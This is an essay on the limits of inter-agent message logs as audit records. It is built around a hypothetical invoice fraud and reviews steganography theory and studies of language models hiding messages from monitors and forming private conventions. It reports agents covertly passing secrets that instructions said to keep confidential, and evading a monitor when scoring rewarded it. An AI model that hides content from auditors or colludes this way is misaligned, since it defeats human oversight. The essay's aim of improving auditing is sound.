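# Message Logs Between AI Agents as Audit Records: Steganography, Hidden Coordination and the Defences

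## What a log of messages between AI agents is supposed to show

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions and any new input, chooses a step, carries it out (a web search, a database query, a bank transfer), reads the result and chooses again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines agents by three abilities that a bare language model lacks: keeping state from one turn to the next, planning, and changing their surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

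Businesses often divide a job among several agents so that each can specialise and hold only the permissions it needs. The agents then have to send one another requests and findings, which the software around them usually stores in a message log, along with the sender, receiver and time of each message. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this practice communication-level logging. Some of the tools it covers store more than text. ReDel, for example, also records the relationships that agents form during a run. When something goes wrong, people read the log and expect to learn why.

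### Three agents and one payment

Suppose a company pays its contractors using three AI agents, each bought from a different supplier. A planner takes in invoices and assigns the work. A researcher checks each invoice against purchase orders and other records. A payment agent holds the bank credentials and makes the transfers.

One morning, four messages appear in the log. At 9:02 the planner asks the researcher to check a roofer's invoice for €48,000, due that day, and the roofer's bank details. At 9:06 the researcher replies that the invoice matches the purchase order and that the bank details look in order. At 9:08 the planner tells the payment agent to pay the invoice to the account on file, and at 9:09 the payment agent reports that it has done so. The money goes to an account that the roofer has never owned, and two weeks later the roofer phones to ask where it is.

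Anyone who reads the log will probably think the case is simple. The researcher agent vouched for incorrect bank details and the other two agents relied on it, so the complaint should go to the researcher's supplier.

The company might want more than four entries before it sends that letter. Each agent also leaves a transcript of its own run, which records its inputs, tool calls and outputs. Some transcripts include a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. But here three different suppliers hold the transcripts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that agents from outside providers can be difficult to observe, and advises customers to ask for logs of tool calls and access history. It also warns that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain what an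 agent did. The message log is the only record that covers all three agents, so the company relies on it heavily.

### Who reads the log, and for what

Engineers read the log most often, to find and fix the step where a run went wrong. Compliance staff use it to check whether the system followed the rules, and IMDA recommends audits at regular intervals as well as after failures. Investigators read it after an incident, followed by the parties who have to assign blame. In this case those are the company, its insurer and the three suppliers, and each has an interest in finding one of the others at fault.

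These readers need different things from the log. An engineer who misreads it loses an afternoon rewriting the researcher's instructions and running test invoices, which may show that the fault is still there. An insurer who misreads it and bills the wrong supplier may never discover the mistake, because the insurer runs no such test.

The second kind of reader needs the log to serve as an audit record, from which an outsider can establish afterwards what happened and why. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) adds that the outsider should be able to check the evidence independently, which matters when suppliers distrust one another. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) break the auditor's job into three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough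 trustworthy evidence to answer these questions, and argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account without this property.

### The argument for keeping every message

The standard advice is to log everything. The current version of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 after comments from more than sixty companies, recommends "logging and tracing each step of an agent workflow and agent-to-agent interactions" to find points of failure. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, recommends storing each message with its time, the identity of the agent that started the exchange, the context and a justification, so that auditors can trace how and why an outcome came about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same advice for agents that communicate through A2A (Agent2Agent), a common message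 standard that lets agents from different makers work together. It warns of chains of delegation in which one agent asks another to delete a file, the other does so, and nobody can tell afterwards who is accountable.

All of this is sensible as far as it goes. But there is a step missing between "we have every message" and "we know why it happened". Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

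1. *Reading.* The auditor reads in each message what its receiver read in it.
2. *Cause.* The message caused what the receiver then did.
3. *Completeness.* Nothing that mattered to the outcome passed between the agents outside the log.
4. *Integrity.* The log contains what the agents really sent and did.

Therefore the log explains the outcome.

If all four hold, the auditor can trace the transfer back to the planner's instruction, the instruction to the researcher's report, and the report to the planner's request, with each entry explaining the next. The auditor relies mainly on completeness and integrity to establish what happened, but also needs reading and cause to establish why. A perfectly preserved log can still mislead the auditor on both reading and cause.

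Each premise is a factual claim about a particular run. It can hold for one invoice and fail for the next.

### Four other histories behind the same entries

On the simple account, the researcher was to blame. We can keep the four log entries word for word and change only the facts behind them, making one premise false at a time.

An auditor can read a message differently from the agent that received it. Over several hundred earlier invoices, the researcher wrote that bank details were "confirmed" when it had looked them up and that they "look in order" when it had not. The planner keeps those exchanges in memory and has come to approve invoices whose details merely "look in order" only if the due date is close. This invoice was due that day, so the planner approved it despite the risk. The log is accurate and complete, and the researcher's message did lead to the payment, but the planner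 understood "not checked" where the auditor understands "checked". This difference can arise without anyone designing it. Agents might also deliberately hide content in ordinary text, which is steganography, and the auditor would be no better placed to detect it. In either case, the evidence lies outside the four log entries. The auditor would have to suspect a hidden meaning, then compare the researcher's phrases with its actual checks over many past invoices.

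A log can fail to show what caused an action even when every message means what it seems to mean. Suppose the researcher's check was simply a mistake, but the payment agent's supplier has set it to pay every approved contractor on the due date, whatever other agents send. The payment agent picked up the invoice from the accounting system at dawn and scheduled the transfer, which would have gone out without the researcher's report or the planner's instruction at 9:08. The loss therefore came from a setting in another supplier's product, not from the researcher's mistake. The log would look the same if the payment agent had acted on the instruction. The problem is worse in the layout that IMDA calls a swarm, where agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed, because the order of entries is an even poorer guide to which step depended on which. To tell whether the instruction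 caused the payment, the auditor needs the payment agent's settings or a second run without the message.

A log can be incomplete even when everything in it is true. Suppose the researcher did its check well, and at 9:06 the account on file was the roofer's own. At 9:07 the planner read a forged letter about new bank details in the morning's e-mail and entered the new number in the contractor file. The payment agent looked up the file two minutes later. The planner's message prompted the transfer, but the destination came from the file, and no agent sent a message about the change. IMDA points out that agents in such systems often share context, memory and intermediate outputs. Information can pass between agents through any of these, and a message log records none of them unless someone has set it up to. Here the researcher did nothing wrong, but its honest report is the log entry that makes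 it look at fault. The file's edit history, if there is one, would show that the account number changed after the check.

That leaves integrity. This time the researcher wrote that it had found no problems but could not confirm the bank details, and the planner acted on that full text. The planner's software also keeps the log, and to save space it stores a shortened version of every message. In the shortened version, the caveat is gone and the bank details "look in order". The auditor therefore blames the researcher for omitting a warning that the researcher did give. No one tampered with the log, but someone with access to it could have produced the same entry on purpose. The researcher's own transcript would reveal the difference, and the researcher's supplier has a strong reason to provide it, while the planner's supplier has less reason to help.

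This last failure has good engineering solutions. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. A ledger records the agent's every step, including those the system blocks, and outsiders can verify it cryptographically. If such a ledger included the original messages, it would have preserved the researcher's caveat. It also helps with completeness, at least for that one agent, because all of the agent's actions pass through the same secure hardware. However, it would also preserve the phrase "look in order" unchanged, and the auditor would still misread it.

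The same four entries therefore fit five histories, including the simple one, and reading the log more carefully will not show which of them happened.

On an ordinary day, agents probably write plain English, act on what they receive and use the channels they have, so the four failures should be rare. But people usually examine a log closely only after a loss, and a side route between agents, or a phrase with a private meaning, is the sort of thing that causes losses. The runs that reach an auditor are therefore a biased sample, and the premises are likely to fail more often in them than in general traffic.

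### What the guidance does and does not state

Integrity is the premise that writers on governance state explicitly. IMDA asks organisations to ensure that nobody can delete records of failures, and Raza and colleagues discuss append-only logs and blockchains. These writers only partly address completeness. Raza and colleagues concede in a table of techniques that logs of prompts, outputs and actions may miss implicit changes of state, which is roughly what happened to the contractor file.

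The sources mostly don't mention reading or cause. IMDA cautions readers about chains of thought, but its advice on logging has no similar caution about messages, which come from the same models. Raza and colleagues want a justification attached to each entry, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the agent under examination writes the justification too. The sample log record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has fields for the two agents' identities, the permissions, the outcome and the duration in milliseconds, but none for the wording of the request. An auditor with only that record could establish that the planner called the payment agent and that the call succeeded, but not whether "the account on file" was the planner's phrase or the payment agent's assumption.

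Nian and colleagues give the most careful treatment, listing five conditions for an audit to reach a reliable verdict. The record must contain the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. It must cover the phases of the run, including retries and approvals. It must include the fields that a rule refers to, link each action back through the chain of delegation, and be protected from being changed without detection. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other four hold. They also prove a small proposition about missing fields, which the payment illustrates. Suppose the company requires human approval before it pays into a recently changed account. If no relevant entry has a field for approvals, no auditor can decide from the log whether the payment broke the rule, however many entries of the same kind the log contains.

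The conditions Nian and colleagues propose cover integrity and much of completeness. They make one important point about cause, that a trace contains what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. They say almost nothing about reading. They consider interpretability as a possible sixth condition but set it aside, arguing that it is largely covered by the fidelity of the record, meaning whether enough fields survive. That seems right for a database query, because the arguments and the returned data leave little to interpret. For a free-text message, it assumes that an auditor who has the full text will understand it correctly. The auditor who misread "the bank details look in order" had every character of the message in the log.

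Many existing logs lack basic information, such as who each message was for. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in company systems with several agents, drew 100 records from a public collection of 1,642 multi-agent runs, spread evenly over eleven combinations of software framework and benchmark. Sixty-four were plain text, 27 were sequences of messages and only nine were structured execution records. Twenty did not include the text of the task. All 100 had at least one step with no explicit recipient, and the study rightly did not let its auditing agent assume that the next agent to speak was the recipient. Where the log names no recipient, an auditor cannot check whether the recipient read the message or whether the message caused what the recipient did next. These were runs on benchmark tasks, and a company that moves money may well keep better records.

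## Steganography: hidden content inside ordinary text

Even if the company's log holds the full, unaltered text of every message, with its recipient and time, an auditor can still miss what one agent told another if the sender used steganography to hide a second message in an ordinary sentence. Comparison with older reports would reveal the private meaning of "look in order", but more reading may achieve very little against a sender who hides messages well, and a theorem limits how much it can achieve.

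### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, traces the scientific study of steganography to a 1983 story about two prisoners planning an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden, who reads every letter and punishes them if he finds a code. They therefore need letters that seem to him to be about the weather but also settle the night and the gate for the escape. In a message log, the sender and receiver are in the prisoners' position and the auditor is in the warden's. The auditor is usually worse placed than the warden, who can hold a letter back, because the auditor tends to read the messages after the harm is done.

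Gustavus Simmons, who invented the story, had the prisoners hide their message in the digits that authenticate their letters. The prisoners insist on these extra digits, which prove who wrote each letter, because the warden might forge letters. Simmons's later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, sums up his finding that the prisoners can give up some of those digits to carry a hidden message without changing the open one. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing right. If the prisoners use eight of the bits for hidden content, the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096, but the letter looks the same as before. This is a slight problem for anyone who hopes to secure a log with cryptographic signatures, because the signatures themselves can carry hidden content. Language models don't normally compute their own signatures, so the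 direct threat to a log is probably small. But the same method works wherever a sender has a free choice that nobody checks, and writing prose involves many free choices.

Steganography, as Hopper and colleagues stress, hides the fact that there is a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. An encrypted entry in the log looks like gibberish, so the auditor knows that its content is hidden and can demand the key. A steganographic entry looks like ordinary text, so the auditor has no reason to ask about it.

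Covert channels are easy to confuse with steganography. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and worries that it will leak the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or encode it in the bill for the service, which the owner legitimately receives. It could also use something "not intended for information transfer at all", such as how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can observe. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for this last kind of path, but later writers extended it to include stored files.

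Hidden content in an agent's message works like the doctored bill in Lampson's example. The auditor has the bill but sees only a price, while the owner can read the data hidden in it. Wider logging does not help with such content, because the message is already in the log. It might catch a signal sent through the computer's load, which leaves no entry in a message log and so breaks the premise that the log is complete. Lampson also noticed that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

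With steganography, the receiver learns something that an equally intelligent outsider cannot get from the same text. Omission and vague wording can also mislead an auditor, but they affect all readers alike. If the researcher agent fails to mention that it never checked the bank details, the planner knows no more than the auditor. If it writes that the details "seem fine", both are left with the same doubt.

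### How often a reader of text must be wrong

The warden's job is a problem in statistics. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of cover text, meaning how often an agent writes each possible message when it is hiding nothing. Let $P_S$ be the distribution when it is hiding something. The auditor sees a message and has to decide which of the two it came from. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between them, and the method is secure to level $\varepsilon$ if

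$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \le \varepsilon .$$

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. At zero, hiding is perfect, because an honest sender is exactly as likely as a dishonest one to produce the messages an auditor sees.

From this we can work out how well any auditor could do. Whatever method the auditor uses, it amounts to a set $A$ of messages that the auditor would flag. The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is the chance that an innocent message falls in that set, $P_C(A)$. The miss rate $\beta$ is the chance that a steganographic message falls outside it, $1 - P_S(A)$. Adding them gives

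$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \left[P_S(A) - P_C(A)\right] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The bracketed term is how much more often the auditor flags text with hidden content than innocent text. Its largest value over all sets $A$ is the total variation distance $\delta$ between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$.

If the relative entropy is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.9. Random guessing would give a sum of 1. If the auditor tolerates false alarms on 5% of innocent messages, at least 85% of the steganographic ones get through. In a log of 1,000 messages, ten of them steganographic, the auditor would flag about fifty innocent messages and at most one or two steganographic ones on average. The bound holds whether the set $A$ is chosen by a linguist, a language model or a computer with unlimited power.

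To illustrate a difference of about 0.02 nats between two distributions, suppose an honest researcher agent has four ways to report that an invoice matches and uses each 25% of the time. A dishonest one uses the first wording 34% of the time and the others 22% each. The difference between these two distributions is 0.019 nats. I doubt that anyone skimming the log would notice it, and a single message gives hardly any evidence of it.

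Hidden content is easier to detect across a whole log than in a single message because, if the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. Sixty messages at 0.02 nats each total 1.2 nats, which raises the cap on the distance to about 0.77 and lowers the minimum sum of the error rates to 0.23. An auditor who knows the expected frequencies might therefore do quite well by testing the whole log for one slight, persistent skew. The sender can respond by deviating less, but to keep the total for sixty messages at 0.02 nats, it has to stay near 0.0003 nats on each. Agents that hide something once a month are therefore much harder to detect than agents that do it in every message.

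Cachin's definition covers wardens with unlimited computing power, which no auditor has. Hopper and colleagues instead use a game in which the warden has limited time. The warden first draws as many samples of innocent text as it likes. It then gets access to a second source and must decide whether it is the steganographic sender or more innocent text. The warden may choose what the sender must hide. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "sender" in the two cases. This is the bracket from the equation above, restricted to methods that a real computer can finish running. The hiding method is secure if no warden within the limits gains an advantage above a small $\varepsilon$.

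Hopper and colleagues prove that such methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The cover text must also vary enough that, at each step, every possible continuation has a probability below one half. Long enough stretches of ordinary business prose often meet this condition.

These results concern an auditor who sees only text. An auditor who can also watch what the receiver does, inspect the models or rerun the task has evidence that the bound doesn't cover.

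### Two bits in every choice of words

The honest researcher in the earlier example had four equally apt wordings for each message. A free choice among four options carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so sixty such messages carry 120 bits, enough for any 36-digit number or two eighteen-digit bank account numbers. If the hidden digits look random, as encrypted digits do, each wording still appears a quarter of the time. The relative entropy is then exactly zero, and the auditor can do no better than chance at detecting the hidden content from the wordings. Every message is also true, so an auditor who checked all sixty against the invoice would approve them.

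A hidden message can do damage with far fewer than 120 bits. One bit is enough to encode whether the researcher really checked the account, which is all the planner needs to know to decide whether to pay.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the four-way choice with real models. One agent saw a secret value from 0 to 3 and picked one of four faithful summaries of the same public report. A second agent read the summary and guessed the value. After 24 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got it right 95% of the time, against 25% for guessing at random. By a standard inequality that converts accuracy into information, each summary then carried at least 1.6 of the possible 2 bits, or nearly 100 bits over sixty messages. Actual models can therefore come close to the textbook figure, at least in a game that supplies the four wordings.

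An organisation can shrink this capacity without detecting hidden messages. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reducing it to zero would take far more drastic measures. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting capacity as a cheaper option. The payment system could similarly replace the researcher's free text with a form, with fields for matched or not, checked or not, and the method used. This would remove most of the free choices, but also the researcher's ability to report something the form's designer didn't foresee, which is a good part of the reason for using a language model.

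### The missing key and the missing baseline

In practice, two agents from different suppliers are unlikely to have what perfect hiding requires. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists the requirements. Even for crude changes to an existing text, the agents must agree on how to encode and decode. For security against a warden with limited computing power, they also need keys or a shared source of pseudo-random numbers, and must know how randomly the sending model picks its words. For security against any warden, they need a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message, used only once), and the sender must be able to calculate its own word probabilities.

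The sender also has to know what innocent text looks like. Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect source of innocent samples, which the sender can rewind and sample again. They call this "the weakest point of all our constructions". A human writer cannot produce ten independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden would exploit that. Later theorists showed that if the sender can only sample from the cover text while the adversary knows everything about it, the sender needs exponentially many samples, which makes secure hiding too slow to be practical.

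As a claim about perfect hiding, this seems right to me. It is less comforting as a claim about message logs, for two reasons.

The sampling problem has become much easier. Older systems hid content in existing text by swapping synonyms or rearranging words, as Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, recount. They used a language model instead, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, so that a program can generate fresh text that both carries a message and follows the model's own distribution. Human judges found the results realistic. In 1983 the cover text was human correspondence, and a model could only approximate that. In an agent log the honest text already comes from a language model. A program that matches the model's distribution has matched the cover text itself. (It still needs access to the model's probabilities, which an agent writing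 ordinary messages doesn't have.)

The second reason is that the auditor also lacks the cover distribution. The usual setup gives the warden an unlimited supply of text known to be innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a model's reasoning text, because collecting innocent samples requires already being able to identify them. Ordinary model text also varies considerably between models and training methods, so a baseline from one model may not fit another. Messages between agents pose the same problem. The company has several hundred old reports from its researcher agent, but if the agent was hiding something all along, those reports can't serve as a baseline of innocent text.

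Model updates make hidden content harder to detect. An auditor who compares the researcher's messages before and after a supplier's update will find a difference whether or not the messages carry hidden content. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, a 2026 paper on models secretly trained to leak information, gives bounds under which large hidden payloads fit within the drift that ordinary fine-tuning causes. It concludes that statistics on the text may not suffice to detect them.

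In practice, people fall back on checking whether a text looks odd to detect hidden content. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check can miss hidden content that looks normal and flag odd text that is a harmless by-product of training. They propose comparing how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps an equally able reader who lacks the code.

The sender only has to evade an auditor who has never seen a certified sample of honest text, so it doesn't need to reach zero relative entropy, Cachin's condition for perfect security. The 0.9 in the worked example was the lower bound for an auditor who knew both distributions exactly.

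### Hiding on request

None of this shows that today's agents hide anything. Researchers have tested whether models hide messages under three conditions that are easy to confuse: when someone asks them to, when training rewards it, and when nobody has asked. Most of the evidence comes from models that were asked to hide a message.

An early evaluation by Motwani and colleagues found that models' steganographic ability was limited but growing, with GPT-4 clearly ahead of the other models tested. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that a later study by Zolkowski and colleagues found frontier models could pass hidden messages. That study's best result on hidden reasoning was only a model that kept track of a two-valued variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues, who partly repeated the work, suspect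 that even this wasn't really hidden reasoning.

In hidden messaging, a model embeds information it already has in innocent text. In hidden reasoning, the model works something out step by step within a text that appears to be about something else, reading its own hidden notes to take each next step. Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models both kinds of task, with instructions and worked examples, while another model scored each text for suspicious features. Several models passed hidden values with near-perfect accuracy, and their texts did not score as suspicious. When they also had to compute the values, they got the first few right, and then their accuracy fell to chance. They had probably worked out the early steps internally and used the text only to record them.

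The exception was a packing puzzle whose answer consists of many more or less arbitrary attempts, which leaves a lot of room for hidden choices. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to keep up hidden reasoning for all 24 steps. It solved 92% of the problems, against 46% when it had to answer without any written steps. Business tasks may leave similar room, since an agent that drafts a delivery schedule, for example, also tries one arrangement after another.

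*NEST* (2026) tested 34 models from several generations and found the same general difficulty. Current frontier models could not sustain reasoning and hiding together, and did better when they wrote meaningless filler instead. This is good news for monitoring a chain of thought, but it matters less for a message log, because agents that send messages only need to hide an answer they have already worked out, which is easier. The researcher agent can reason in its own transcript, or elsewhere, and then hide the answer in a sentence to the planner.

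*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors good reasons for distrust when a capable model reports that a message hides nothing. The researchers had Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash write 7,200 responses to everyday requests. Each response was supposed to carry a private message under one of six rules, and the model that wrote it then tried to recover the message, knowing the rule. The researchers also wrote a program that was given the private message and tested whether fixed procedures could reconstruct it from the text.

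In 168 responses, the message was present but the model failed to find it. Most earlier studies would have counted these as failures to hide the message. In 706 responses, 675 of them from Gemini, the checker found the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified, some of which the researchers recognised only after studying the responses. As a control, they paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages and got no matches, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence. However, the checker finds only patterns that people have thought to include, and a match shows that the message can be reconstructed but does not prove that the model meant to put it there.

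The models differed greatly in their ability to recover hidden messages. Gemini recovered 157 messages from 158 texts, nearly all of which it had written, while GPT recovered 19 from the same texts and Claude recovered one. An auditor who used Claude as the decoder would have cleared almost all of them. On a separate set of 72 texts, also by Gemini, Claude went from 5 recoveries to 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. Claude had failed mostly because it didn't know the method, which a real auditor wouldn't know either.

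A language model used as a decoder may also be right that a hidden message exists but get a character of it wrong, which matters when an investigator needs to know which account number an agent passed on. Tailor and colleagues took texts that Gemini had decoded correctly and changed a single character of the hidden message in 58 of them. Gemini returned the old message 44 times and the changed one four times, perhaps because it filled in the most likely word. When the researchers replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

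The comparison also shows that results vary too much between models to support a general claim about whether models can hide text. Under one rule that called for a long response, Gemini complied fully in 338 of 400 responses, Claude in 262 and GPT in 17. Most of GPT's responses were too short.

### Hiding after training

Training mainly makes hidden messaging easier. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. The reward rose with the accuracy of the hidden values and fell as a monitoring model rated the output more suspicious. Hidden messaging became nearly perfect within about a hundred training steps. Hidden reasoning was stuck at 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. In the packing puzzle, however, the same model learned hidden reasoning in about twenty steps.

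That run rewarded every correct hidden step. In a more realistic version that rewarded only the final answer, the small model learned nothing. A much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached perfect answers by step 30 and adopted the hidden notation it had been shown, although it got no reward for using it. Schulz and colleagues also had six models imitate worked examples. The models that learned hidden reasoning at all took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps to learn it as to learn messaging.

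Some results on steganography are weaker than their titles suggest. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes models that lost reward whenever their reasoning contained certain strings. The models learned to write substitutes for those strings and kept using the reasoning to do the task. But Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning stayed legible, so a human reader would notice something strange. This makes the substitutes closer to slang than to steganography in the prisoners' sense.

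In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Liu trained Qwen3.6-27B to pass a single hidden bit to another copy of itself. All ten runs ended with perfect decoding, compared with 55% accuracy in control runs where the sender could not see the bit. Liu describes the setting as constructed and makes no claim about collusion in deployed agents.

In all these experiments except the one on forbidden strings, the researchers set out to teach models to hide messages. Mathew and colleagues have shown that agents under pressure from a monitor can also start hiding messages when nobody directly rewards them for it. This is more worrying for an auditor because the agent's supplier may not know about it either.

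### Hiding that nobody asked for

Motwani and colleagues argue that incentives may lead agents to hide information even when nobody asks them to. If two agents do better on their main goal by colluding but lose points if caught, secret collusion scores best, honest work second and open collusion worst. Training or trial and error that raises the score will then push the agents towards secrecy, whether or not they have anything resembling an intention to deceive. The argument depends on the agents being able to hide their collusion, which was doubtful for most models in 2024 and is less doubtful now.

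Evidence from ordinary use is thin and hard to interpret. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 with very peculiar wording, and say it is unclear whether this was harmless or an attempt at a code. Given the detection bound, the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against hidden reasoning than it seems, because observers would probably have noticed clumsy hiding by now but could have missed hiding that was done well.

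Dineen and colleagues report the clearest experimental case. They gave the agents no code or example of one, and they instructed the sender to keep the secret value confidential. In a second version, the sender wrote its own messages, and a monitor screened each one before delivery. After sixty rounds, the receiver in the GPT-5.6 Sol pairs identified the secret in 98.8% of the final tests, and the monitor had approved every final message. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the sender, however, the monitor rejected nearly all of the final messages.

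Nobody asked these agents to hide anything, but the team scored only when the receiver acted correctly on the secret, so the scoring rewarded what the instructions forbade. A company could easily create the same conflict by accident, for instance by telling its agents to keep one supplier's data from another and then rating those agents on how quickly invoices clear.

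## Private meanings that agents form by working together

A sender who uses steganography intends to hide something and usually has to agree on a method with the receiver beforehand. The researcher agent in the invoice case did neither. Through use alone, the planner came to read the researcher's "confirmed" as "checked" and "look in order" as "not checked". An honest bookkeeper might easily write either phrase.

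### How a phrase gets a meaning without an agreement

The usual philosophical account of this goes back to David Lewis's 1969 book on convention, which starts from what game theorists call coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and don't mind whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's, as long as both go to the same place. If they met at Luigi's last week, each has a reason to go there again, because each expects the other to.

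Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation, subject to several conditions. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes. Each member also prefers that everyone follow it, provided that nearly everyone does. A different regularity would have worked as well if the others had followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention by this definition, but eating and sleeping are not. A convention doesn't require an explicit agreement. Hume made this point more than two centuries earlier with the example of two men in a rowing boat who keep the same stroke without having promised each other to do so.

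Lewis extended the idea to meaning with signalling games. A sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an act. Both gain only if the act suits the state. In the invoice case, the states are "looked up" and "not looked up", the signals are the two phrases, and the acts are approving the invoice and treating it as a risk. If the researcher keeps one phrase for each state and the planner responds accordingly, the pair has a signalling system. Swapping the phrases would work equally well. If the researcher wrote "look in order" every time, the planner would learn nothing from the phrase. With more states, some can have their own signal while others share one.

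Ordinary English favours one of the two systems, since "confirmed" is stronger than "look in order". The Stanford entry reports that several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge. The difference in strength might lead a suspicious auditor to guess that "look in order" meant less than it seemed to, but two equally bland phrases would give no such clue.

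Some philosophers deny that conventions require common knowledge, even among people, so language models might form them without having any. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention. An auditor can read a log as long as the sender's wording varies with the facts and the receiver's acts vary with the wording, whatever either of them knows. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single person can form conventions with past and future selves. An agent that keeps notes for its own later runs might do the same, and its memory file would then be as hard to read as its messages.

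### What an overhearer misses

People constantly develop private meanings. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of directing a visitor to the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building the first time, and just to "the patio" the next. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several pictures, a listener tries to identify it, and the same pictures reappear in later rounds. According to *From partners to populations* (2021), the best-known result is that messages become much shorter over the rounds.

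An auditor is like someone overhearing such a game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, describe a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark that tested this. Listeners who could talk to the speaker matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but could not join in got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. People who began listening at the third round got only 68–73%, even though they could stop and restart the recording. An auditor who opens the log in the week of the loss is in a similar position to these latecomers. Starting from the agents' first exchange should help, but the auditor still can't ask what a phrase meant, as the planner could ask the researcher.

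Wang and colleagues then tested seven vision-language models as overhearers, using transcripts from ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The students used about half as many words by the second round, and every pair matched every card. Three large commercial models averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures, and none of the seven improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to interpret pictures, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model reads a text log. The lack of improvement is more worrying, because a company that uses a model to audit its logs will rely on it to learn from earlier entries.

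### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can settle on a shared name with nobody in charge, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The researchers repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each choose a name from the same ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached consensus.

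In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed switched 97.3% of the time. First choices were evenly split, but by the third interaction agents chose M about 56% of the time because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. Later interactions strengthened this preference. An auditor who tested each agent on its own would have found no preference and could not have predicted the group's preference for M.

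A group could also be made to abandon the letter it had settled on. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. The number needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. If something similar happened in a business, one supplier's agent could change what a phrase means to all the others, and an auditor's notes on the phrase would be out of date.

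That is an extrapolation from a very simple game. The agents scored points for matching and had instructions to consider past rounds. The letters carried no information, so an outsider who saw every agent write M would miss nothing. The experiment shows that habits can spread through feedback between pairs of agents, but a habit becomes a problem for an auditor only when it also conveys information.

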